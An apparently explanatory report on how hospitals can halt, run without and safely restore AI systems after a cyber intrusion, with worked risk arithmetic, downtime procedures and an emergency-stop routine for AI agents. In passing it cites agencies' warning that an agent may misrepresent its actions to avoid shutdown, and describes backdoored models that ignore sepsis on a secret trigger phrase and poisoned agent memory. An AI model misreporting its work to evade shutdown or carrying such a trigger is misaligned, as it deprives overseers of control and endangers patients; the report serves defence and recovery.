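| 5% | 23 | Continue | Continue |
| 20% | 32 | Halt | Continue |
| 40% | 44 | Halt | Continue |
| 60% | 56 | Halt | Halt |

A hospital with poor downtime procedures has to keep using a system it thinks is 40 per cent likely to be compromised, because its nurses would miss even more cases without it. With good procedures, it would halt the system and miss 30 cases instead of 44. The better procedures save 20 cases per 1,000 patients in an ordinary outage, and during an intrusion they also let the hospital halt the system on weaker evidence of compromise.

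The first two figures can come from trials and drills, but the third is largely guesswork because the attacker decides how much damage to do. If a tampered system would miss 200 cases instead of 80, the limit falls from one in six to one in 18. When the hospital is unsure how many cases a tampered system would miss, it should plan with a high estimate.

Nobody will know *p* exactly either. The hospital can still work out beforehand how far each kind of evidence should move its estimate. Suppose its security staff think that an intruder in the office network has a 2 per cent chance of having altered the sepsis system. An alarm then goes off that would sound for 90 per cent of tampered systems and 5 per cent of sound ones. The chance of tampering is now

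(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 per cent,

and the hospital should halt if nurses alone would miss 30. If the starting chance had been 0.5 per cent, the same alarm would have raised it only to about 8 per cent, and the hospital should continue. This is why the agencies tell operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones.

### Degraded modes

The hospital also has several choices between normal running and a full halt.

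| Degraded mode | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cut outside connections | Remote control by the intruder | Changes the intruder has already made |
| Freeze updates to the model, prompts and documents | New tampering through the update system | Earlier tampering, and flaws that an update would fix |
| Remove the power to act | Harm from the system's own actions | Bad advice that staff follow |
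| Require a second human check | Harm from bad advice | Extra work, and checkers who simply agree |
| Fall back to a known-good version | Tampering with the model, settings or documents | Tampered patient data, and the flaw that let the intruder in |

**Cutting connections.** In a July guide to isolating vital systems, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes a five-step plan for a fictional electricity company. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, then stops remote access from inside its own premises. Next it cuts the links between the control systems and its other networks, then the less important links to other control systems. The last step is complete isolation. The company defines the trigger for each step in advance, so it can respond to a growing threat without cutting every connection at once.

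If the AI runs in a supplier's cloud, cutting all outside connections halts it. A model on the hospital's own machines can keep running if it does not depend on an outside service for logins, certificates or the correct time.

Isolation also does not stop an intruder who is already inside. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA's advice to assume that, in a conflict, attackers "will have some access" to the operational network. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that isolation is not enough without controls inside the network. Xage has a commercial interest in this argument, but it follows from CISA's assumption.

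A freeze on updates should cover the system's instructions and reference documents as well as the model. The hospital still needs a way to install an urgent security fix after two people have checked it. Otherwise, a freeze lasting weeks will leave the system open to attacks the supplier already knows how to stop.

Operators can reduce an AI system by removing its power to act. For example, a system that could order blood tests can go back to only suggesting them. Revoking its permissions in the ordering software is much safer than instructing the model not to order anything, because an intruder may control how the model responds to instructions.

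**A second check.** Nurses should examine the patient before they look at the score, because a low score may influence what they find. Suppose this takes enough of their time that they miss 24 cases with a sound system, but it limits the damage from a tampered one to 40. Using the system with the check then misses 24 + 16*p* cases. If nurses alone would miss 30, the best choice is:

- normal running while the chance of tampering is below about 9 per cent;
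- running with the check between 9 and 38 per cent;
- a halt above 38 per cent.

After the alarm that raised the chance to 27 per cent, the hospital would therefore do better to add the check than to halt the system. It may not have enough nurses to keep up the check for more than a day or two.

Going back to a known-good version works only if someone verified that version before the intrusion began and the hospital stored it where the intruder could not reach it. It doesn't help if the intruder is changing patients' vital-sign data before it reaches the model, because even a sound model will give wrong scores from wrong data.

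### Triggers, authority and deadlines

Staff should not have to do this arithmetic at three in the morning. Doctors and nurses can estimate in advance how many cases they would miss, security staff can estimate what each alarm means, and together they can turn the results into a short table of instructions. One for the sepsis system might look like this:

| Trigger | First action | Who may order it | Time allowed |
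|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder is in the hospital network, with no sign of access to the AI | Cut outside connections the AI can do without; freeze updates | Security engineer on duty | 15 minutes |
| Someone has logged in to the AI server or changed a file without explanation | Remove the power to act; add the second check | Security engineer, who tells the senior nurse | 10 minutes |
| A test patient gets a wrong answer twice | Halt, or switch to a tested standby | Senior nurse or security engineer | 5 minutes |
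| A nurse finds a dangerous answer about a real patient | Stop using the system on that ward | Nurse in charge of the ward | At once |
| The supplier says an intruder may have altered the model | Halt, or switch to a standby from another supplier | Senior nurse or security engineer | 15 minutes |

The time allowed for the decision should depend on how quickly harm builds up. At 200 patients a day, using a tampered system instead of nurses alone would cause about 0.4 extra missed cases an hour, while needlessly halting a sound system would cause about 0.08 an hour. Leaving a tampered system running during a two-hour meeting about whether to halt it could therefore cause about 0.8 extra missed cases.

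If nobody decides within the time allowed, the person on duty should switch the system to its next safer mode. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a similar default. For the sepsis system, the safer mode might be the second check, because a full halt at night would be dangerous if too few nurses were available to score patients by hand.

One person should be able to order a halt without waiting for a manager, and the hospital should not punish anyone for an honest mistake. Restarting the system can require approval from more people, since the hospital will have time to consult them. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice for water companies, recommends keeping a hard copy of isolation plans. The hospital should also print its table of triggers, because an intruder may have locked or altered the copy on the network.

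### Stopping an AI agent in mid-task

Stopping an AI agent is more complicated than stopping a system that only gives scores, because an agent may be halfway through changing something. Suppose a hospital uses one to move 40 follow-up appointments from a clinic that is closing. When an alarm goes off, the agent has cancelled all 40 and rebooked 25. If the hospital switches it off then, 15 patients have no appointment, and staff may not know.

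The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that people should be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse what it has done. It also says that agents should stop and ask a person when they are unsure. The agencies do not set out a full procedure for an emergency stop, but the hospital can build one from their recommendations:

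1. **Stop new work.** Block new tasks, and stop the agent from creating sub-agents, which are further agents that do parts of its work.
2. **List the open actions.** Use logs that the agent cannot change. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, so the agent's own account is not reliable enough.
3. **Finish or reverse each one.** Choose whichever leaves patients safer. A booking clerk can rebook the other 15 appointments or restore the old ones.
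4. **Revoke its credentials.** Cancel the logins and access keys of the agent and its sub-agents, along with any accounts they created.
5. **Record its state.** Save its instructions, memory, unfinished tasks and recent actions where the agent cannot reach them.
6. **Hand over to a named person.** Give that person the list of open actions, with a deadline for each.

If an intruder may be controlling the agent, the hospital should first revoke the agent's credentials. Staff should then finish or reverse the open actions themselves and check the 25 completed bookings. If the hospital is stopping the agent only as a precaution, it could give the agent two minutes to finish under supervision, which would save the clerk some work.

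Revoking credentials can fail if other systems check the agent's permission only when it starts, because the agent then keeps its access until the next restart. The agencies therefore recommend checking permission at every request. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. Short expiry times help during an attack because the agent will lose its access even if the hospital's login system is too damaged to revoke it. Staff also need to look for keys that the agent has copied elsewhere, like the signing key that let agents back in at OpenAI.

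The saved memory is evidence and may contain hidden instructions from the attacker, so the hospital should not load it into a replacement agent until investigators have examined it.

Good design makes this easier. If the agent books each new appointment before cancelling the old one, the hospital can stop it at any moment and every patient will still have at least one appointment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that follows both rules should leave little dangerous work unfinished when it stops.

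### Attackers who want a halt

One objection to making an AI system easy to halt is that an attacker can cause an outage just by raising an alarm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, which ran the largest pipeline for refined fuel in the United States. After attackers breached its office IT in 2021, the company shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

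A service can continue after its AI system is halted. The American Hospital Association (2026) relays CISA's view that isolation could let essential services continue during an emergency instead of shutting down completely, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wants operators to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months. If a hospital's nurses can work without the AI, an attacker gains much less from a false alarm that halts it.

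Refusing to halt would also let an attacker do more harm. In the example, provoking a halt causes 10 extra missed cases per 1,000 patients, while tampering with a system that is never halted causes 60. If nurses alone would miss 50 cases, a provoked halt causes 30 extra, so the objection is much stronger for hospitals with poor downtime procedures. Those hospitals should rely more on the second check and a tested standby.

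The hospital can also make it harder for an attacker to trigger a halt. An attacker may be able to fake one signal, such as a strange login, so a single signal should only switch the system to a degraded mode. A full halt should require a second, independent signal or the judgement of a person who has seen the system give a wrong answer.

### False alarms

Frequent false alarms can also make staff stop trusting warnings, even when no attacker caused the alarms. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further mistakes. In their example of AI that predicts when a generator will fail, they require that false alarms be rare and that alarms give staff enough context to act.

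Following the decision rule mechanically would make this problem worse. A limit of one in six means the hospital should accept up to five needless halts for every justified one, if all the halts last equally long, but nurses who have been through five needless halts may well ignore the sixth.

The degraded modes reduce the number of full halts. With the earlier figures, one alarm raises the chance of tampering from 2 to 27 per cent, which is enough to justify a second check. If a second, independent alarm of the same quality also goes off, the chance rises to about 87 per cent, and the hospital should halt the system. The hospital should not wait for both alarms before doing anything, because both would go off for only 81 per cent of tampered systems, compared with 90 per cent for one alarm.

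After each halt, the hospital should tell staff what caused it and whether the system was sound. If an alarm keeps turning out to be false, the security team should fix it or change the action it triggers before nurses find ways to ignore it.

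## Working without the AI system during downtime

When a hospital halts or loses an AI system, staff follow the downtime procedure, a prepared way to do the system's work until it comes back. Past attacks on hospitals give some idea of how long the procedure has to last and which patients are most at risk.

### Hospitals that lost their computers

The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links ransomware attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. It compares the attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later (described in the appendix). This is fairer than comparing them with all other hospitals, because attacked hospitals tend to be busier and less rural.

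According to the main results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient numbers fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent. SecureWorld (2024), describing an earlier version of the study, reported this as a rise from about three deaths per 100 Medicare inpatients to four, or 42 to 67 extra deaths over the six years studied.

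These are averages over 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, and some attacks on hospitals cause little or no disruption. In an earlier manuscript, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that deaths rose most at hospitals with particularly severe attacks, so a hospital should plan for worse than the average. The study covers only Medicare patients and cannot show which lost system led to which death.

McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed most of the patients missing from attacked hospitals, with no evidence of more deaths among the patients those nearby hospitals admitted. Something similar happened in England in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread through the National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day,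 while total activity across the health service did not change significantly.

Neighbouring hospitals may struggle to take in extra patients during an attack. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. Visits stayed above their earlier level after the attack ended, so part of the increase probably had another cause. The study covers only one attack, but it is a good reason for a hospital to ask its neighbours before planning to send them patients.

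In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 132 kinds of harm from 59 published studies and another 184 from Reddit posts. Two groups stood out as at risk: patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, who cannot wait for care, and patients with conditions such as cancer or diabetes, who depend on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly. These totals count reports, some of them from anonymous posts, so they do not show how common each harm is.

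In 2020, attackers disabled the technology for giving chemotherapy at the University of Vermont Medical Center. A nurse there told reporters that she could compare the following weeks only to working in a burns unit after the Boston Marathon bombing. In 2024, an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, led to cancelled transfusions and operations. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

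A downtime procedure may have to last for weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a 2025 article, puts the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days. Ireland's health service lost all its clinical and non-clinical systems in a 2021 cyberattack, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. PwC, which reviewed the attack for the health service, found that restoring the servers took about four months, even though the attackers had handed over a decryption key within a week. Shorter outages are much more common. In a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), the Boston radiologist Ellen Sun cited a finding that about 30 per cent of unplanned radiology outages last 12 hours or more.

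Hospitals can lose their computers without being attacked. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected disruption to nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals. Of these services, 58.5 per cent were non-clinical or could not be classified, and the study detected lost connections rather than harm to patients. The failure hit hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas a ransomware attack usually hits one hospital or group. A hospital cannot send patients to a neighbour that has lost the same system, and an outage at an AI supplier with many hospital customers could cause the same problem.

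Nearly all this evidence concerns hospitals that lost large parts of their IT. Losing one AI tool while the records and scanners keep working should do much less harm. Nobody appears to have published a study of how patients fare when only the AI fails, and the mortality figures above should not be used to estimate it. They are more relevant to an intrusion that takes down the AI along with everything else.

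### What to put in the procedure

Staff first have to know that the AI is off. A label on the screen helps, but staff might not look at it for an hour, so a named person should phone or visit every affected area with a prepared message that explains what is off, since when, and which printed instructions to use. The usual channels may be down too. *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* notes that attacks have cut off both electronic records and messaging over hospital Wi-Fi. Sun suggests Microsoft Teams or WhatsApp, but Teams will not work if it depends on a login service that the hospital has shut down, and WhatsApp puts patients' details on private phones. The hospital should therefore also keep some basic mobile phones or radios and a printed list of numbers.

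The procedure should then assign each of the system's tasks to a role, such as "the nurse in charge of the ward". People easily forget tasks that the system did in the background. In 2019 an Alabama hospital lost its computers for eight days, and staff could not monitor fetal heartbeats. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit alleging that the doctor would otherwise have seen a baby's distress in time to perform a caesarean. If an AI system monitors patients continuously, someone has to check on them at set times while it is off.

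Printed decision rules should use only information that staff can see, measure or ask for. Staff also need paper versions of any forms that the system normally fills in. A hospital can adapt existing examples of these. ASPR TRACIE (2025), a US government information service for health emergencies, lists other hospitals' downtime checklists and procedures, including a paper order form for scans.

Staff also need a copy of essential data. When ransomware locked every computer at Israel's Hillel Yaffe hospital in 2021, staff did not know which patients had appointments or even who was on their wards, according to *When all computers shut down*. A hospital could copy a list of patients, with their locations, allergies and medicines, to a laptop in each department every four hours. The copy should be read-only, so that nobody creates a second version of the records, and it has to open without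 the hospital's login service. Ransomware can lock a connected laptop too, so staff should disconnect it between copies and print the most important pages.

The number of extra staff follows from the time the manual method takes. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to prioritise 60 emergency calls an hour, and asking the questions on a printed card adds 90 seconds to each call. The extra work is

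60 calls × 1.5 minutes = 90 minutes in every hour,

so the service needs at least 1.5 more call-takers. In practice it needs two or three, because calls arrive unevenly.

If there are not enough staff, the hospital has to take on less work. It should decide in advance which appointments it will postpone and at what point it will ask ambulances to go elsewhere. Patients already in the hospital should get extra staff first, because deaths rose in that group in the US study and many of them are too ill to move.

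Someone will have to enter the paper records into the computers later, so each form needs the patient's name and number, the time, what staff decided and who decided it. It should also note that the AI was off, or a doctor who reads the record next year may assume that the AI had checked the patient.

### Ranking emergency scans by hand

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to move head scans with suspected bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list. The hospital takes 96 emergency head scans a day, with nine an hour between 17:00 and 21:00 and three an hour the rest of the time. One radiologist can read six an hour, so the queue grows by three scans an hour during the evening. By 21:00, 12 scans are waiting, and a new scan at the back of the queue would wait two hours.

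If a second radiologist works from 17:00 to 21:00, the two can read 12 scans an hour. There is then hardly any queue, so the order in which they read them makes little difference. The hospital can make up for most of what it has lost by adding this one four-hour shift, as long as somebody is available to work it.

It still needs a way to spot the most urgent scans. Radiographers, who operate the scanners, could use a card like this one, although the hospital's own doctors would have to set the criteria:

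| Priority | What the radiographer sees or asks | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Drowsy or hard to wake; new weakness or trouble speaking; a seizure; a head injury while taking blood thinners; a sudden, very severe headache | Ring the radiologist before the patient leaves the scanner |
| Amber | A head injury with repeated vomiting or a period of unconsciousness | Read within 30 minutes |
| Green | Everyone else | Read in order of arrival |

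Suppose the card marks 40 of every 50 bleeds as red, while the tool would flag 47. At the end of the evening rush, some of the ten patients whose bleeds the card didn't mark red could wait up to two hours if one radiologist is working, but only a few minutes if two are.

A radiographer using the card can identify urgent scans only by the patient's symptoms. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Radiology Triage* lists a commercial package that flags 12 conditions, including blood clots in the lungs that show up on scans taken for another reason. Without the software, the radiographer would have no reason to mark such a scan as urgent, so only a shorter queue would get it read sooner.

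On the first day of this example, the hospital cuts its internet connection at 14:00 because of an intruder, which disables both the AI tool and the standby at a second provider. At 16:00 the security team also shuts down the image archive, so radiologists have to read scans on the scanners' own screens.

| Time | Action | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Confirm that scores have stopped; ring the scanner rooms and the emergency department; put up "AI off" signs | Radiology coordinator |
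| 14:10 | Start using the card; re-sort the scans already waiting, and ignore the tool's scores if an intruder may have altered them | Radiographers and radiologist |
| 15:00 | Call in a second radiologist for the evening; check that nobody has missed a red scan | Coordinator |
| 16:00 | Move to the scanner screens; switch to paper requests and a paper log; phone urgent findings through and have the doctor repeat them back | Radiologists and radiographers |
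| 17:00 | Postpone scans that can wait until morning; ask the ambulance service to take some head injuries elsewhere | Duty manager |
| 18:00 to 21:00 | Count the waiting scans every hour; call a third radiologist if any amber scan has waited 30 minutes | Coordinator |
| 22:00 | Go through the log together at the change of shift | Both shifts |
| 23:00 to 07:00 | Keep one radiologist in the building and another on call; count the queue every two hours | Night coordinator |
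| 08:00 | Compare the log with the scanners' own lists to find any scan that nobody has read | Coordinator |
| 09:00 to 14:00 | Review the postponed requests; arrange staff for the next seven days; print more forms | Duty manager |

As Sun advises, the central log records the scans, who read them, any critical findings and when someone told the patient's doctor. The night radiologist has to be in the building because they can't read scans from home without the internet connection.

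The second radiologist matters even more after 16:00. If reading a scan at the scanner took 15 minutes instead of 10, one radiologist could read only four an hour, and 20 scans would be waiting by 21:00. With three new scans arriving every hour overnight, the queue would shrink by only one an hour and would not clear until 17:00 the next day, when the next rush begins. With two radiologists, only four scans would be waiting by 21:00, and postponing or diverting one scan an hour would prevent that queue.

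**The third week.** The hospital can cover one bad day with overtime and goodwill. By the third week staff are tired, and work that the hospital postponed on the first day may have become urgent. The procedure should now follow a weekly routine:

| Day | Action |
|---|---|
| Every day | Hold a short meeting at 08:00; count unread scans; brief anyone who is new to the card |
| Monday | Replace overtime with temporary staff; the evening shift alone takes 28 radiologist hours a week |
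| Tuesday | Have a doctor review every postponed request, because a scan that could wait a day may not be able to wait three weeks |
| Wednesday | Check which bleeds the card missed, and improve it |
| Thursday | Ask neighbouring hospitals and the ambulance service whether they can go on taking patients |
| Friday | Arrange weekend cover; check stocks of forms; start typing up the paper records on a computer with no network connection |

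After two weeks, the hospital will have about 1,300 scans with known results. If 5 per cent show a bleed and the card caught 80 per cent of those, it missed about 13 bleeds. A doctor can read those 13 requests in an hour and may find a symptom that belongs on the red list. Typing up 1,300 forms at three minutes each would take 65 hours, which is another reason to start before the computers are back.

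### Whether staff can still do the work

Many hospitals still routinely rank scans by hand. Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* notes that radiology practices already provide 24-hour cover without AI triage. But people who have used a tool for years may have lost some of the skill it replaced, and newer staff may never have learned it.

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI tool can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648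 that the doctors did without it in the three months after.

Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the fall, experienced doctors became noticeably worse at working without it within three months.

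There are good reasons to doubt that the AI was the only cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see other patients. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the patients may have been different and the doctors more hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

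Two of the study's own results add to the doubt. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they started using it, so something besides dependence on AI may have changed. Much of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the smaller drop among the 14 men could have been due to chance. An unusually good three months before the doctors started using AI could explain part of this. In a published reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, three of the researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

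A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
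|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. A small loss of skill could have gone unnoticed because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They had also gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

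Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people get used to working without the tool. If so, a hospital should expect its staff to perform worst at the start of an outage, when they are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and should put its extra people on the first few shifts.

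van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, argue that losing practice at one task is not always harmful. Doctors may put the attention they save into other parts of the examination. It becomes unsafe, they say, if the hospital does not preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well staff perform with and without it.

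Practice with the AI off may not be enough. The Polish doctors did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice, and their unaided results still fell. If the AI did cause the fall, staff probably also need feedback on what they miss.

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer than hospitals have. The Polish researchers' reply to van de Sande and colleagues cites a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. Pilots can practise in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. Hospital staff can similarly practise on old cases with known outcomes.

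For the scan-ranking tool, a practice schedule could look like this:

- On one scan in 20, the radiographer chooses a priority from the card before the AI's score appears. The hospital still uses the score, so no patient loses the benefit of the tool.
- Every three months, each radiographer ranks 20 old scan requests and then sees which patients had a bleed.
- Once a month, the department works for an hour with the ranking off, at a quiet time and with a second radiologist present.

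Nobody has tested whether this schedule would preserve the skill, but it would let the hospital measure that skill. At 96 scans a day, the first exercise would produce about 1,750 results a year, including about 88 bleeds. That is enough to judge the department but not each person in it. Even in colonoscopy, where growths are much more common than bleeds are here, reliably detecting a fall like the Polish one would take roughly 800 examinations before and 800 after. The hospital could also use the pooled results to measure how many bleeds staff miss when they rank scans without the tool, which it needs to know when deciding whether to halt the tool.

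## Restoring AI systems to service after an intrusion

While staff work by hand, technicians rebuild the AI system and the services it depends on. If they hurry, they may restore the intruder's changes along with the system, or leave the intruder a way back in.

NIST's two main guides to restoring systems are old. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-34; Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) covers disruptions of every kind, and *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (SP 800-184; Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) covers attacks. NIST still listed both editions in 2026, although the 2016 guide relies on an incident response guide that NIST has since replaced. A newer draft by Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) covers only industrial control systems.

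There is little AI-specific advice on restoring systems after an intrusion. NIST's draft AI profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile (SI stands for "super intelligence"), was still under review in November 2026. It sets out desirable outcomes without specific instructions, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is more concrete but consists mostly of checklists. Researchers have also neglected recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, classed only 2 of the 452 safeguards it found as recovery measures.

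### What to restore first

Suppose a hospital's sepsis warning system runs on its own servers, looks up drug doses in the hospital's protocols and can order blood tests. The hospital should reconnect things in this order:

1. Identity and network services, because whoever controls the logins can change everything else.
2. Data, including settings, protocols and patient records, because a sound model gives wrong answers from altered data.
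3. The serving system and the model, which technicians can now test with data they trust.
4. Connections to other systems, starting with the feeds that bring in vital signs and ending with the screens that show warnings to nurses.
5. The power to order blood tests, because a wrong action can do harm before anyone has checked it.

Changing passwords is not enough to complete the first step. Bartock and colleagues warn that an intruder who keeps one account that controls the login service can undo the whole recovery. That account could belong to a forgotten administrator or a management tool. They also recommend establishing trust in the data that controls the infrastructure before business data, so the hospital should check its permissions and network settings before its patient records.

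Restoring a clean model doesn't help if the intruder can still edit its instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against assuming that a new model ends the incident. It proposes returning an agent's network and messaging permissions gradually, after the organisation has replaced credentials, checked the permission rules and run small trial tasks.

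Investigators also need time before rebuilding starts. Bartock and colleagues say they should first know roughly what the intruder was after and be highly confident that they understand how the intruder keeps access. Starting recovery or cutting off the intruder's access too early can alert the intruder.

### Choosing a restore point

Bartock and colleagues use the investigators' timeline to find the last known good state of the data. This is difficult if nobody knows when the intruder first got in. Suppose the hospital discovers on 20 March that someone has altered its dosing protocols, but its older logs are incomplete. Staff make four legitimate edits to the protocols a day, and each takes 15 minutes to check and redo. The investigators estimate the chances in this table, which are invented:

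| Restore point | Chance that it predates the intruder | Edits to redo | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 70% | 40 | 10 hours |
| 1 March | 95% | 76 | 19 hours |
| 1 February | 99% | 188 | 47 hours |

If restoring a tampered protocol would do as much harm as losing *H* hours of staff time, the expected cost of each choice is

staff time + chance of restoring tampering × *H*.

The 1 March copy is a better choice than the 10 March copy if *H* is more than 36 hours, and the 1 February copy is better than the 1 March copy if *H* is more than 700 hours. A wrong dose could kill someone, so the hospital should choose the 1 February copy and accept the extra 28 hours of work.

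Other parts of the system need different restore points. The hospital can use a signed release of the model, prompts and thresholds from before 1 February, and loses nothing if they have not changed since. Doctors need the last seven weeks of patient records, so the hospital should restore the latest copy of those and check it for unexplained changes since 1 February. Technicians should install any missing security fixes before they connect the older software to the network.

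Restoring AI agents involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because agents store memories and instructions as they work. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), every successful restoration in the main test also removed the one legitimate update the researchers had made. Frequent verified copies reduce this loss. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's state at each step. In ten trials, an AI auditor correctly identified the step at which malicious content had entered, and the system restored the agent's state from the previous step. This evidence is limited because the trials were few and covered only one kind of attack, and it would be harder to identify when a slow intrusion began.

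### Three checks on the restored model

**Hashes and signatures.** Technicians use a machine the intruder never reached to compare every file with the signed list of hashes from the offline backup. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that comparing only the weights can miss the most likely places for tampering. The check should also cover adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), the tokenizer, prompts, tool descriptions and permission rules.

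Comparing hashes is the strongest of the three checks for hidden changes to files, provided the hospital signed a clean version, but it does not test whether the parts work together. A hospital that uses a supplier's model cannot check the weights, so it needs the supplier's written statement of what it checked and must rely more on the other two checks.

Technicians feed stored data from past patients into the system where the monitors would normally connect, and compare the warnings on the screen with the ones the system gave before the intrusion. This tests the whole pipeline, including the alert threshold. CoSAI notes that AI models generally do not give exactly the same output twice, so the hospital has to decide beforehand what counts as a match. For a sepsis score, it could require a difference of less than 0.01 and the same decision about whether to alert. For dosing advice, it could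 require the same drug, dose and warnings.

If a share *p* of all cases would produce a mismatch, the chance of seeing none in *n* random cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true mismatch rate *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of finding no mismatch in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A hospital that finds none can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n* for *n* cases without a mismatch, so 3,000 such cases would lower it to 0.1 per cent. A single mismatch in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and technicians should find its cause before continuing.

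At 200 patients a day, an error rate of 1 per cent would still mean two wrong results daily. The calculation behind that rate is valid only if the test cases are drawn at random from the hospital's ordinary patients and the intruder has not seen them. Hand-picked difficult cases are useful, but they cannot replace the random sample.

Random cases are poor at finding tampering aimed at rare inputs. Suppose an intruder makes the system ignore sepsis in patients who take an uncommon drug, and one patient in 2,000 takes it. The chance that 300 random cases include no such patient is

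(1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent.

The hospital would treat one of these patients every ten days on average. It would have to test the system on about 6,000 randomly chosen past cases to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. If the tampering responds only to a secret phrase in a patient's notes, no number of past cases will reveal it, because the phrase has never appeared in them.

The hospital can partly make up for this by testing extra cases from groups in which a mistake would be most dangerous, such as newborns. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden functions in models, also recommends analysing the weights, but accepts that certainty may never be possible. It suggests using models from more than one developer, so that a compromise at one developer does not affect every model.

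The system then goes through a trial run, scoring current patients while nurses continue to score them by hand without seeing its output. NIST's 2010 guide describes, but does not require, a similar practice of running a system in two places until the organisation trusts the recovered one. A trial can expose faults that tests on stored cases miss, such as a ward whose monitors have the wrong time. It should last at least 24 hours to cover every shift.

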